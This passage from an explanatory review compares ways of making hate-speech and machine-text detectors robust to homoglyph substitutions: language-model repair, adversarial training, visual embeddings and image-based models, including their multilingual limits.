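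The study gives no prices or speeds. Looking up a character in a table takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a language model needs to process its instructions and rewrite the whole tweet. If the instructions contain ten altered tweets and their repairs, the model processes about 20 tweets' worth of text for each tweet it corrects. The platform could reduce this computing by sending the model only posts that fail a mixed-script check, but it would miss words written entirely in one foreign script.

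Relying on one model has other risks. Two models given the same task differed by 0.24 in similarity on real tweets, so a platform that changed its supplier would have to test everything again. It may be forced to change, as users of Google's Perspective API found when Google announced that the API would close. A repair model can also fail on particular characters, as popular chatbots did in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, and anyone who finds one can exploit it until somebody notices.

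GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024. Newer models might repair more of the text and censor less of it, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with them.

### Training on altered text

A developer can also leave the text as it is and teach the model to handle homoglyphs, usually by adversarial training. The altered training examples carry the correct labels, so the model learns that "pеace" with a Cyrillic "е" appears in the same kinds of sentence as "peace". This method requires no extra computation when the system is running, because the model processes each message as before.

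Cooper and colleagues provide a direct comparison with repair. They trained and tested the four detectors on the same version of the 700 tweets each time, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Version of the tweets | F1 after training |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| Unidecode | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Repaired by people | 0.91 to 0.94 |

Training helped with unrepaired tweets, as it had in the 2023 study, and also made Unidecode useful, when before it had been nearly useless. A detector can evidently learn that "rease" means "peace" if the misspelling is consistent, so the repair doesn't have to produce correct English when the developer can train the detector on its output.

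#### Characters missing from the training data

It is much less clear how well this training works for characters that weren't in the training data. A tokeniser treats two lookalikes of "e" as no more similar than any other two characters, so learning one doesn't automatically help the model with another. The cross-validation can't show how well the training carries over to new characters, because the same common Cyrillic letters appear in nearly all the tweets.

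Visual embeddings, which include information about a character's shape, are meant to close this gap. If the vector of an unfamiliar letter is close to that of Latin "a", the model can treat the letter much like "a" without having been trained on it. Eger and colleagues, who made the VIPER program, built such vectors from small pictures of single characters and also tried adversarial training. Both methods made their systems more robust, but the systems still did worse on altered text than on clean text. Unlike PIXEL, a model that uses these embeddings still receives characters one by one, so it cannot recognise that "rn" looks like "m".

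#### Cleaning and training together

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, found that it was a mistake to clean the training texts in the same way as the incoming ones. Its cleaning program converts Cyrillic, Greek and styled lookalikes and deletes invisible characters. An earlier version of the system cleaned both sets of texts. This removed the deliberate alterations in some of the training texts, from which the model could have learned to handle such changes. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it has to judge.

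That arrangement offers some protection when the table misses a homoglyph, since the model has had some exposure to the ones it misses. The finding doesn't contradict the hate-speech results, in which detectors trained on repaired tweets did best. Cooper and colleagues never trained a detector on raw tweets and then tested it on repaired ones, so the two approaches haven't been compared on the same data.

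#### Performance on ordinary text

Training on altered text could make a model worse at plain text, but there is little evidence either way. When the hate-speech studies trained detectors on altered tweets, they tested them only on other altered tweets. The closest evidence comes from image generators. Struppek and colleagues trained the text encoder to ignore five lookalike characters, and picture quality barely changed.

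If a developer adds homoglyphs only to the hateful examples in a training set, the model may learn to treat Cyrillic letters as a sign of hatred and flag an innocent post that quotes a Russian name. Adding homoglyphs to the harmless examples at the same rate should prevent this.

### Posts in many languages

Nearly all these repairs assume that the text should be in Latin letters. On a platform that also receives Russian posts, OCR has to distinguish Russian "сор" (litter) from English "cop", which looks the same in an image. Software set to English will misread the Russian word, while software that accepts both alphabets may keep the Cyrillic letters in a disguised English word. The language must be identified first, but homoglyphs can also cause errors in language detection.

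Fill-in repair would be worse, since it replaces a whole Russian post with underscores. Direct repair looks more promising because a language model can probably tell a Russian sentence from an English one with a few odd letters. But in the 2025 study the model was instructed to replace all non-Latin characters, so a platform would have to write new instructions and test them in every language. Training on altered text also requires labelled posts and suitable lookalikes for each language, because altered English examples won't teach a model much about Latin letters hidden in Russian words.

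Image-based models don't have to decide which alphabet a letter belongs to, so they can treat "сор" as a shape and work out its meaning from the surrounding words. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* suggests trying this for language detection, which might have prevented Twitter from labelling English tweets as Czech. But a model can accept every script without understanding every language. On a test of sorting sentences by topic, the largest MIXAR model scored an average of 78.5 in the eight languages it was trained on and 28.7 in 14 others. A text-based model with the same training data scored 77.8 and 26.2.

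A model that receives only an image of the text also can't detect that a character has been swapped, so it can't flag an imitation of PayPal's address. A platform that wants to catch fraudulent links as well as disguised abuse would have to keep the original characters and check them separately.

Most platforms, then, would find it easier to repair suspicious posts directly than to add an image-based model, and a detector trained on raw text could catch some of what the repair misses. The weak point is the step that flags posts as suspicious, which has to work in every language the platform accepts. None of these studies tested such a step.
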